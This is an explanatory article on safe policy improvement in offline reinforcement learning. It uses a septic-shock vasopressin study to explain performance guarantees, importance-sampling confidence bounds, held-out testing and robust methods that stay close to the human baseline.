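# High-confidence safe policy improvement over a human behavior policy

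## What it means to do no worse than the human who made the records

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards they bring. Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning the program can learn only from a fixed set of records, often of decisions that people made. Safe policy improvement adds the condition that, with a probability the user chooses, the new way of deciding must earn on average at least about as much as the way that produced the records. Researchers have proposed safe policy improvement methods for medical treatment, online advertising and dialogue systems, where a bad change can do serious harm and may stay in force for a long time.

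### A treatment rule learned from records

In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure so low that organs begin to fail. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add another, vasopressin, but they have little guidance on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used a program to learn a rule for starting vasopressin from the records of 3,608 such patients at five Californian hospitals. They then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, but under the rule 87% would have received it, typically while on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

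The rule disagrees with the doctors about more than half of the patients, and the study tested it only on records. Across the validation data, the rule earned an estimated 31 points more reward than the clinicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 patients set aside from the original Californian hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the rule could be worse than the clinicians there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) uses a case of this kind to explain that a cautious hospital should ask for a guarantee, with high confidence, that the new treatment policy is at least as good as the one its doctors already follow. Making that requirement precise takes a few definitions.

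A *state* is the information available to the program at one moment. In the vasopressin study it combines a patient's fixed characteristics, such as age and weight, with 14 features that change from hour to hour, such as vital signs and laboratory values. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here starting vasopressin or not starting it. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened after an action. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated theirs from in-hospital death, blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the dose of norepinephrine, using weights they fixed beforehand. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one recorded episode, here one hospital stay, up to 120 hours.

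The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The study used 0.99 per hour, so a reward at hour 120 still counts for about 30% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.95, it would count for 0.2%. When the researchers reran their analysis with that value, the link between following the rule and surviving weakened enough that chance could explain it. The meaning of "better" therefore depends partly on a number the designers choose. The *performance* of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, the average over an unlimited number of patients treated under it.

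The last term is the *behavior policy*, or *baseline*, π_b, which is the policy that produced the records. Many doctors made the decisions in these hospitals, but π_b combines them into a single policy. If they started vasopressin for 30% of the patients in some state, π_b gives that action a probability of 0.3 there, whether each doctor started it for some patients or three in ten doctors always did and the rest never did. Doing no worse than "the human" therefore means doing no worse than average practice, which is a lower standard than matching the best doctor.

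### The guarantee and what is random in it

A learning procedure achieves safe policy improvement if the policy π_new that it returns satisfies

P( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The slack ζ is the amount by which the new policy may fall short of the baseline without breaking the guarantee. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls it the admissible performance loss. It has the same units as the return, so if returns range from 0 to 1, a slack of 0.02 permits a loss of up to 2% of that range. Despite the name "improvement", a policy can therefore satisfy the formula without improving on the baseline, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

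The failure probability δ is taken over the possible datasets. The doctors' policy is fixed, and so is the way patients respond to treatment, though nobody knows it exactly. The dataset is random because different patients could have come in, and the same treatments could have turned out differently. Since the procedure computes π_new from the dataset, π_new is random too.

Imagine a hundred hospitals with the same kinds of patients and the same habits of treatment. Each keeps its own records and runs the same learning procedure on them with δ = 0.05. Chance deals each hospital a different dataset, so they end up with different policies. Under the guarantee, on average at most five of the hundred get a policy that falls short of their doctors by more than ζ. How far short those five fall, the formula leaves open. (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement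 with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a different reading, in which the dataset stays fixed and the probability expresses uncertainty about the environment. The inequality looks the same, but the hundred hospitals become a hundred ways the world might be.)

δ describes the learning procedure, not the chance that a patient comes to harm. Suppose the return is 1 if a patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and that 60% survive under the doctors and 62% under the new policy. The new policy meets the guarantee even with no slack. But 38% of patients still die under it, and they may include some whom the doctors would have saved.

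Thomas lets the procedure output *No Solution Found* when it cannot certify any new policy. The doctors then carry on as before, and the guarantee holds. Now suppose a procedure outputs No Solution Found 95 times in 100 and otherwise returns a terrible policy. It satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0.05, because it returns a bad policy only 5% of the time. But every policy it returns is bad, so a hospital that receives a new policy cannot conclude with 95% confidence that this policy is good. The guarantee means that, with probability 0.95, the procedure will return either a good policy or none. Thomas makes this point with a similar example.

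All of this assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas's dissertation gives the example of a bacterium that becomes resistant to a treatment after the records end. The old data then make the treatment look better than it now is, and no choice of δ corrects for that. The Californian records run from 2012 to 2023, long enough for such changes to be a concern.

### The lucky rare action

Ordinary offline learning has no such guarantee. Its simplest form, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, calculates from the records how often each action led to each outcome, treats those frequencies as the true probabilities, and picks the policy that does best in the resulting estimated model. This can go wrong even in a problem with one state and one decision.

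This example is adapted from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Suppose all patients look alike. The usual treatment always brings a partial recovery, with a reward of 0.5. Ten rarely used treatments each bring a full recovery, with a reward of 1, in a quarter of patients and nothing in the rest, so the true average reward of each is 0.25. Of the 100 patients in the records, 80 had the usual treatment and two had each of the rare ones. If the doctors treat in these proportions, their performance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

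The chance that both patients given a particular rare treatment recovered fully is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. If they did, that treatment's average in the records is 1, twice that of the usual treatment. With ten rare treatments, the chance that this happens for at least one is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, about 48%. The program then picks one such treatment for every future patient, and performance drops from 0.45 to 0.25. A procedure that fails this often far exceeds δ = 0.05, unless the user tolerates a slack of 0.2.

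Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so over many datasets a rare treatment's recorded average would centre on 1/4. But taking the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high, and estimates from two patients err the most. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a systematic over-estimation of poorly sampled actions. More records help less than one would hope if some actions stay rare. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 upwards there is a one-state problem in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the data and the program still loses, on average, nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

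Critics raised the same worry in 2019 about programs that learn sepsis treatment from real patient data by estimating the value of each action, according to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024). Among the most severely ill patients, the actions clinicians usually take have consistently low rewards, while rarer actions can have high but noisy estimates. A program that trusts those estimates may learn to recommend dangerous treatments for these patients.

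One repair is to lower each action's average before comparing, and to lower it more when the action has fewer records. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a rule that subtracts the penalty √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n) ), where A is the number of actions and n is how often the action appears in the records. In the example, with eleven treatments and δ = 0.05, the usual treatment loses about 0.20 and drops to 0.30, while the lucky treatment loses 1.23 and drops to −0.23. A rare treatment would need seven full recoveries in seven patients to overtake the usual one, and the chance of that is one in 16,384.

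### Copying is safe, and useless

An even simpler way never to fall below the doctors is to do exactly what they do. If π_new = π_b, the two performances are equal, and the guarantee holds with certainty for any δ and with no slack. A procedure that always outputs No Solution Found is just as safe. Because the guarantee is so easy to meet, a good method stands out by how often it finds a real improvement while still meeting it.

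The two aims conflict. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that imitation stays close to the recorded evidence but ignores outcomes, while maximising value uses the outcomes but drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. Imitation can do surprisingly well. In the example above, a program that always gives the most common treatment earns 0.5 against the doctors' 0.45 without using any outcomes, but only because the doctors were mostly right. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that this approach can fail completely once the best action makes up less than half of the records.

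Most safe policy improvement methods fall between these extremes. They either test a candidate policy on records held back from the learning, or copy the human where records are sparse and optimise elsewhere. This caution requires more data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, concede that their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones before they produce an improvement.

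This work grew out of conservative policy iteration. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that mixing a small enough share of a new policy into the current one improves performance, provided the new policy has a real advantage on average. Their method requires restarting the environment in states drawn from a chosen distribution and gathering new experience there, which a hospital cannot do with a closed archive.

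### Other meanings of "safe"

"Safe" here means only that the procedure seldom returns a policy that performs worse than the baseline by more than the slack. Laroche and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term" in reinforcement learning, and two of its other meanings are easy to confuse with this one.

*Safe exploration* means avoiding damage while learning by acting. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) studies a strict version, in which each policy the program tries during learning must perform at least as well as the one before it. An offline learner doesn't act while it learns, so it can do no damage until it is deployed.

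*Respecting a harm limit* means keeping the probability of some bad event below a fixed level, whatever the return. Galesloot and colleagues do this with a shield, a filter that removes actions whose worst-case risk of leading to an unsafe state is too high. A policy can achieve a higher return than the doctors and still exceed the limit. If the doctors exceed it themselves, matching them does not show that a policy is safe. Galesloot and colleagues object to the usual terminology for this reason, because safe policy improvement assumes the baseline is safe and does not bound the safety of the new policy.

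A guarantee on return would also cover harm if the reward already counted every harm at its proper weight, which Papini and colleagues explicitly assume. The assumption matters for the vasopressin reward, which adds death to lactate, blood pressure and other components. A policy could raise that sum by improving blood pressure and lactate while slightly more patients died. The study estimated that the rule did better on every component, including death, but a guarantee on the total would have held even if the total had risen while more patients died. The remaining questions are whether a hospital can learn anything about harm from a guarantee on return and, if it can't, what would have to be added to the records or the method.

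## Testing a candidate policy on held-out records

A hospital can check a new treatment policy the way a scientist checks a hypothesis, on data that played no part in suggesting it. High Confidence Policy Improvement, the method that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, turns this idea into a guarantee. The user chooses a failure probability δ and a threshold ρ₋, usually the performance of the doctors' own policy. The method then takes four steps:

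1. Put one fifth of the recorded trajectories into a search set and four fifths into a test set.
2. Use the search set to find one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate from the test set a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, which is a number that exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise output No Solution Found.

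The method makes an error only if it returns a candidate whose true performance is below ρ₋. In that case the bound, which was at least ρ₋, must have exceeded the true performance, and this happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds for any search in step 2, although a bad search leads to No Solution Found more often.

### Why only one candidate takes the test

Suppose the program tested 20 candidates on the same records and returned any that passed. If all 20 were slightly worse than the doctors and each independently had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the multiple-comparisons problem. A search through policies makes it severe because it compares thousands of candidates and favours those that happen to suit the records. When Thomas chose and tested a policy on the same data, the error rate rose well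 above the allowed level.

Reserving the test set solves the multiple-comparisons problem. Once the search ends, the candidate is fixed, and the test records are a fresh sample that had no influence on it. For each candidate the search could have produced, the bound fails with probability at most δ, so it also fails with probability at most δ overall. But if the hospital responds to a failed test by trying another candidate on the same records, the problem returns.

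Splitting the data has a drawback, which Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) describe in *SNPL*. When improvements are small compared with the noise, a policy that looks acceptable in one part of the data often fails in the other. Their method instead chooses and tests a policy on the whole dataset. It limits how much any single record can influence the choice and corrects the bounds for the influence that remains. On data from a technology company that sends text messages to its users, the method raised the rate of finding an acceptable policy by up to 300%. It handles only problems with a single decision per record, not sequences of treatments.

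### Reweighting the doctors' records

The test records contain outcomes under the doctors' decisions, so the hospital has to estimate what would happen under the candidate. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the doctors would.

Let P_b(τ) be the probability that the doctors' policy π_b produces the trajectory τ, and P_e(τ) the probability that the candidate π_e does. Each is a product of two kinds of factor: the probabilities of the patient's states and responses, and the probabilities of the chosen actions. The patient's factors are the same in both products, because a patient responds to the treatment and not to the policy that chose it. They cancel in the ratio, which leaves the *importance weight*:

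w(τ) = P_e(τ) / P_b(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π_e(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

A program can therefore calculate the weight without knowing anything about how patients respond. Multiplying it by the return R(τ), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives the *importance-weighted return* X = w(τ)R(τ). Its average over trajectories produced by the doctors is

E_b[X] = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_e(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ) R(τ) = ρ(π_e).

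So each recorded trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance. This requires knowing the exact probabilities with which the doctors chose their actions, and a later section covers the usual case, in which they are unknown. The doctors must also have sometimes taken every action that the candidate might take. If they never took some action, the sum leaves out the trajectories that contain it. Since returns are never negative here, the average is then too low, so a lower bound on it is still a valid lower bound on the candidate's performance.

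Unbiased estimates can still be very unreliable. Thomas used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random around a small grid to evaluate a much better policy. The average of the weighted returns was 0.900, correct to three decimal places. But about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, while the largest was 68. The largest possible value was about 10⁶⁰, because with four actions the ratio at each step could be nearly 4, and an episode could last 100 steps. A small sample from such a distribution usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

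The second danger is that a few lucky outcomes can inflate the estimate, as the rare treatments from the previous section show. Doctors gave each of these treatments to 2% of patients. If a candidate always gives the lucky one, the two patients who received it each have a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 98 have a weight of zero. The estimate is (50 + 50)/100 = 1, the same overestimate that Basic RL made. Weighting the records doesn't remove the effect of luck, so the lower bound has to account for it.

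### Three ways to calculate the bound

The strictest bound comes from a *concentration inequality*, a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. The best-known one, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound by subtracting b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the average of n values, where b is the largest possible value. With b near 10⁶⁰, a useful bound would require about 10¹²⁰ trajectories.

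Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh found a way around this in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They replace every weighted return above a cap c with c itself. Capping can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance. The bound is

average of min(Xᵢ, c) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n),

where V is the sample variance of the capped values. A low cap throws away real performance, and a high one makes the second term large. The method picks c using a random twentieth of the test records and calculates the bound from the rest. It needs this separation because the theorem holds only for a cap fixed independently of the records it is applied to, a condition that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also attaches to bounds of this kind.

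With the lucky treatment, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the capped average is 0.02c for any cap c up to 50, while the second term alone subtracts 0.087c. Higher caps lower the bound further. The bound is therefore negative for every cap, and the method outputs No Solution Found.

The second option is Student's t-test, which subtracts t × s/√n from the average. Here s is the sample standard deviation, and t is about 1.7 for δ = 0.05 and a moderately large sample. The test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is false for any finite number of trajectories but becomes a better approximation as the number grows.

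The third is the bootstrap. The program draws 2,000 samples from the recorded values, with replacement, averages each one, and calculates the bound from the spread of these averages after correcting for bias and skew. The method assumes that this spread matches how the average would vary across real datasets, which is also false, since the recorded values are only a sample. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" if it rests on either of these two assumptions. They argue that the bootstrap is dependable enough for researchers to use it widely in medicine. They add that changes in the environment over time may do more damage than a slightly wrong distribution.

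To compare the concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap, they drew samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and calculated 95% lower bounds on its mean. They ran 100,000 trials at each sample size, from 20 to 2,000 values. The concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was low with small samples and approached 5% with large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. In a larger run that began with samples of five, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

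That experiment suits the two approximate methods, because a long upper tail tends to make a lower bound too cautious, whereas a rare disaster tends to make it too high. Suppose a policy keeps 99% of patients alive, the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the test set holds 100 patients treated under that policy, so all the weights are 1. The chance that none of them dies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The standard deviation is then zero and every bootstrap sample averages 1, so both methods give a lower bound of 1. This is above the true value of 0.99, and the difference amounts to one death per 100 patients. Both methods therefore fail at least 37% of the time, although the user asked for an error rate of 5%. When no one in the test set dies, the concentration inequality with c = 1 gives a bound of 0.91, which is correct.

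### Searching for a candidate that will pass

An ordinary learning program looks for the policy with the highest estimated return. That policy often has very uneven weights, which would give a poor lower bound and fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the search set to predict the lower bound each policy would get with as many trajectories as the test set contains. Among the policies predicted to pass, the program picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

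The search estimates the return with *weighted importance sampling*, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This estimate varies less but is biased. The bias does not weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the search.

When there are few trajectories, the search can overfit and choose a candidate that does well on the search set but fails the test. To reduce this risk, the program keeps the candidate close to the doctors' current policy π₀ by considering only mixtures απ + (1 − α)π₀, where π is the optimised policy. If the doctors choose a treatment with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must choose it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The program selects α by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the search set and scoring it on the rest.

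### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems with δ = 0.05. In one of them, the standard Mountain Car problem, a car with a weak engine must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. With the concentration inequality, the method never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but it produced improvements with 900. Cross-validation reduced this number to 400. With the bootstrap, the method could certify an improvement from as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000, it found an optimal policy under all three bounds.

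Another problem was choosing advertisements for visitors to the website of a large company. The paper describes this as an application to real data, but Thomas's dissertation explains that the visitors came from a simulator trained on that data. The program chose between two groups of advertisements at each of up to ten visits. In one test of the bounds, the current policy drew clicks on 0.432% of visits. From the records of 100,000 simulated users, the concentration inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for a new policy. The new policy's true rate, measured over another two million users, was 0.496%. The bound was correct and high enough to justify the change, but it certified only about a quarter of the real gain.

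The method wrongly certified a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car and in none in the other two problems, far below the permitted 5%, although the advertising results came from only ten runs. These low error rates partly reflect an overly cautious bound, and a less cautious one could have approved more good policies. In all these simulations, the method was given the old policy's exact action probabilities and the environment never changed. The experiments support the mathematics, but they don't show how well its assumptions hold in a hospital.

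### The threshold is an estimate too

The guarantee compares the candidate with ρ₋, which Thomas and colleagues set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, the method can approve a policy that is worse than the doctors without violating the guarantee. Suppose 60% of patients survive under the doctors and the hospital estimates this rate from 400 patients. It has about a 12% chance of observing a survival rate of 57% or less. With a threshold of 0.57, a policy under which 58% survive counts as good, though two more patients in every hundred die than under the doctors.

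One fix is to split δ between the two estimates. The hospital calculates an upper bound on the doctors' performance that fails with probability at most δ/2 and uses it as the threshold. It then tests the candidate with a lower bound that also fails with probability at most δ/2. The probability that either bound fails is then at most δ, even if both use the same records. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.014 to the doctors' observed survival rate when there are 10,000 patients and 0.068 when there are 400, which would hide most realistic improvements.

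It is usually better to bound the difference directly. For each trajectory, let

Dᵢ = (wᵢ − 1)Rᵢ.

The average of wᵢRᵢ is the candidate's performance and the average of Rᵢ is the doctors' performance, so the average of Dᵢ is the candidate's improvement over the doctors. The hospital accepts the candidate if a lower bound on this improvement is at least zero, or at least −ζ if it tolerates a drop in performance of up to ζ. Dᵢ is never below −1, so the capped bound applies again after adding 1 to every value.

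This way, much of the noise cancels. Suppose there is one decision per patient and the candidate agrees with the doctors on 90% of patients. For the other 10%, the doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability, while the candidate always chooses the first. If the survival rate is 60% whatever the treatment, the standard deviation of Dᵢ is 0.24. When the two performances are estimated separately, the standard deviations are 0.55 for the candidate and 0.49 for the doctors, and the two margins add up. The combined margin is more than four times as wide, so the same precision requires well over ten times as many records.

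Cho and colleagues bound the difference this way and let the user set the permitted loss as a percentage of the baseline. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that generate N answers and return the highest-scoring one. The method chooses an N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement over a single answer is positive. It calculates the bounds for all values of N jointly to avoid the multiple-comparisons problem. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of records grows.

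### Using the method again and again

A hospital that adopts a new policy will collect new records under it and may want to improve it further. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm for this Daedalus. In each round, it runs the best policy approved so far, adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set, and searches for another candidate. When it approves one, it empties the test set, because those records have influenced which policy produces the next records.

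Each round returns a policy worse than ρ₋ with probability at most δ. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one such error in k rounds was at most 2δ, however large k was. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, the bound after ten rounds is therefore 50% rather than 10%. After 20 rounds it reaches 100% and provides no guarantee.

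If the rounds were independent, the chance of an error in ten rounds would be at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the rounds share the search set, and Thomas notes that nobody had shown that this smaller figure applies. A hospital that wants at most a 5% chance of any error in ten rounds can set δ to 0.005 in each round. This loosens the bound only modestly, because δ enters the concentration inequality through a logarithm. The second term of the bound grows by 62% and the third by 27%.

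In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. This leaves more records for each test, but old test records can influence later candidates, so the strict guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. They expected the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to outweigh this small bias. Repeated improvement made better use of data than a single round, because better policies produce more informative records. With 200 trajectories in Mountain Car and either approximate bound, it reached a return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round.

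Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, extend the guarantee to an unlimited number of rounds. The simplest version of their scheme divides a total failure probability α among the tests in the proportions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With α = 0.05, the first test is allowed a failure probability of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.0042. Their full method wastes less of α because, when a test approves a policy, the method reallocates that test's share to later tests.

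Tangri and Calliess use a bound based on betting, which lets the user check the results while records are still coming in. With an ordinary bound, a hospital that checks every week and stops as soon as the candidate passes has many chances to pass a bad candidate by luck, and the error rate exceeds δ. In the betting method, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each record against the claim that the true average has a certain value. If the claim is true, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method can therefore reject the value as soon as the money reaches that level. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses bounds with the same property to find the best of several policies.

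The candidates in Tangri and Calliess's setting come from a simulator, so they do not depend on the test records. Their test checks whether a cost stays within a limit instead of comparing returns. Capping the weights is harmless when comparing returns, but here it makes the estimated cost too low, so they have to assume that no weight exceeds the cap.

### Long sequences of decisions

The weight is a product with one factor per decision, so it can grow exponentially with the number of decisions (the *horizon*). If the doctors take an action with probability 0.1 and the candidate takes it with probability 0.9, the ratio is 9. After ten such steps, the weight is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The candidate would follow this path about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but the doctors would follow it only once in ten billion cases. A million records would almost certainly not contain it, so the estimate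 would leave out the candidate's results on this path.

Few records may have a weight above zero even if the candidate differs only slightly from the doctors. Suppose that at each of 120 hourly decisions, the candidate always takes the action that the doctors choose 95% of the time. The doctors agree with it for a whole stay with probability 0.95¹²⁰, or one in 471. In a dataset of 3,608 patients, the size of the Californian vasopressin data, about eight would have a weight above zero, and each would count 471 times.

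*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example with an exact formula. A program makes H decisions between two actions and receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses the first action every time. The old policy chooses at random, and the candidate always chooses the first action, so the candidate's true performance is 1. The variance of the importance sampling estimate from n trajectories is (2^H − 1)/n. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 trajectories for ten decisions and about 100 million for 20. Weighted importance sampling also does poorly, because its estimate is 0 until the data include a trajectory that takes the first action every time. With ten decisions and 100 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none does.

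*Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later decisions cannot affect that reward. This reduces the variance in many problems. On the grid described earlier, it lowered the largest observed value from 68 to 1.6. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as with survival to discharge. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, show that with a finite horizon it does not always reduce the variance.

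Recent work has produced tighter bounds, mainly for problems with one decision. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) applies betting to weighted rewards with no known upper limit. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives guarantees that can hold even when the variance of the weighted rewards is infinite. Such results make better use of the available records but cannot replace trajectories missing from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) still finds that the number of trajectories needed to evaluate a single policy by importance sampling includes a factor exponential in the horizon.

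A more effective remedy is to reduce the number of decisions that contribute to the variance. Guo and colleagues study policies that choose among *options*, fixed routines lasting several steps. If the old and new policies choose among the same routines, and each routine lasts at least five steps, then 20 steps contain at most four choices, and the worst-case variance falls from the order of 2²⁰, about a million, to 2⁴, or 16. If instead the new policy changes only one three-step routine that occurs once per trajectory, only those three steps contribute, however long the trajectory is. In a simulated taxi problem, using routines of two or three steps cut the squared error by about a factor of ten.

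Another proposal is to drop the older ratios from the product when they seem to have little connection with the current reward. This lowers the variance but introduces a bias that disappears only as the data grow, so the estimate cannot support a strict guarantee from a fixed number of records. For a hospital with 120 hourly decisions, the strict test is therefore practical mainly for candidate policies that differ from the doctors' choices at only a few moments.

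## Copying the human wherever the data are thin

The held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. A hospital may have thousands of records of ordinary patients and only a few of unusual ones. A candidate that treats the ordinary patients better can fail the test because of how it treats the unusual ones, and the hospital then loses the whole improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) proposed deciding state by state, so that the new policy departs from the baseline only where the data support a change. The method uses an estimated model of how patients respond to treatment, so it avoids importance weights but has to allow for errors in the model.

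### Every model that fits the records

The frequencies in the estimated model may differ from the true probabilities. Petrik and colleagues limit the error with a bound that depends on n(s,a), the number of times action a appears in state s:

e(s,a) = √( (2 / n(s,a)) × ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state add up to at most e(s,a), for all state-action pairs at once. In a problem with 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.22 for a pair with 1,000 records and 0.71 for a pair with 100. The total can never exceed 2, so the bound is useless for a pair with 12 records or fewer, where it is above 2.

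The models that stay within these bounds form a set Ξ, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy whose gain over the baseline is largest in the worst of these models:

maximise over π: the minimum over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

where ρ(π, M) is the performance π would have if M were the true model. *Regret* is what a policy loses compared with the baseline, so maximising the worst-case gain is the same as minimising the worst-case regret. The baseline gains exactly zero over itself in every model, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. If Ξ contains the true model, the chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the baseline, with no slack.

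### One model for both policies

The formula evaluates both policies in the same model. An example adapted from the paper shows why this matters. Suppose patients are treated in two stages. At the first stage, the records are plentiful and the new policy earns 1 point more than the doctors. At the second stage, both policies choose the same treatment, but the records are so sparse that its reward could be −10 or +10. The new policy's total is −9 and the doctors' is −10 if the reward is −10, and the totals are 11 and 10 if it is +10.

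The new policy earns 1 point more than the doctors' policy in every model. A more obvious test, which compares the new policy's worst case with the doctors' best case, would still reject it because −9 is less than 10. But the new policy gets −9 only if the second treatment is harmful, and the doctors get 10 only if that treatment is beneficial. The test would reject even the doctors' own policy, whose worst case is −10. Comparing the policies within each model avoids this problem, and directly bounding the difference in their performance has a similar advantage in the held-out test.

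When the policies are compared in the same model, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose treatment A gains 1 point over the doctors in one possible model and nothing in another, while treatment B does the reverse. Always giving A or always giving B could gain nothing, but giving each to a random half of the patients guarantees an average gain of 0.5 points.

The worst-case difference between the new policy and the baseline is also very hard to compute. To find the worst model for a single policy, a program can work backwards through the states and pick the most harmful transitions in each. The worst model for a difference must be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline at the same time. Because both policies may pass through the same states, a choice that hurts one may hurt the other, so the program can no longer treat the states separately. Petrik and colleagues prove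 that the problem is NP-hard, even if the new policy is fixed and only its worst-case gain has to be calculated. This means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Their proof translates logical formulas into models, so that finding the worst model would show whether a formula can be true.

One approximation ignores the model's errors for the actions the baseline takes. The baseline's performance is then the same in every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case problem that can be solved efficiently. The justification is that the baseline produced the data, so its actions should have many records. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation reliably improved on the baseline over 40 runs, even with few records. Optimising the estimated model directly could produce a policy much worse than the baseline.

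The justification is weaker for a human baseline. Petrik and colleagues assume that the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, but doctors in a group usually vary in what they do. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes each available action some of the time, the approximation ignores all errors in the estimated model and becomes Basic RL, which treats that model as correct.

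### Charging a penalty for rare actions

Petrik and colleagues also describe a simpler method, the *reward-adjusted model*, or RaMDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions). It keeps the estimated transition probabilities but lowers each reward by an amount that depends on the error bound:

adjusted reward = r(s,a) − (γR_max / (1 − γ)) × e(s,a)

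R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward. The adjustment extends the first section's penalty on rarely used treatments to sequences of decisions. If the true model lies within the error bounds, a policy's performance in the adjusted model never exceeds its true performance. The method finds the best policy in the adjusted model and returns it if its adjusted performance exceeds the baseline's best-case performance. Otherwise it keeps the baseline.

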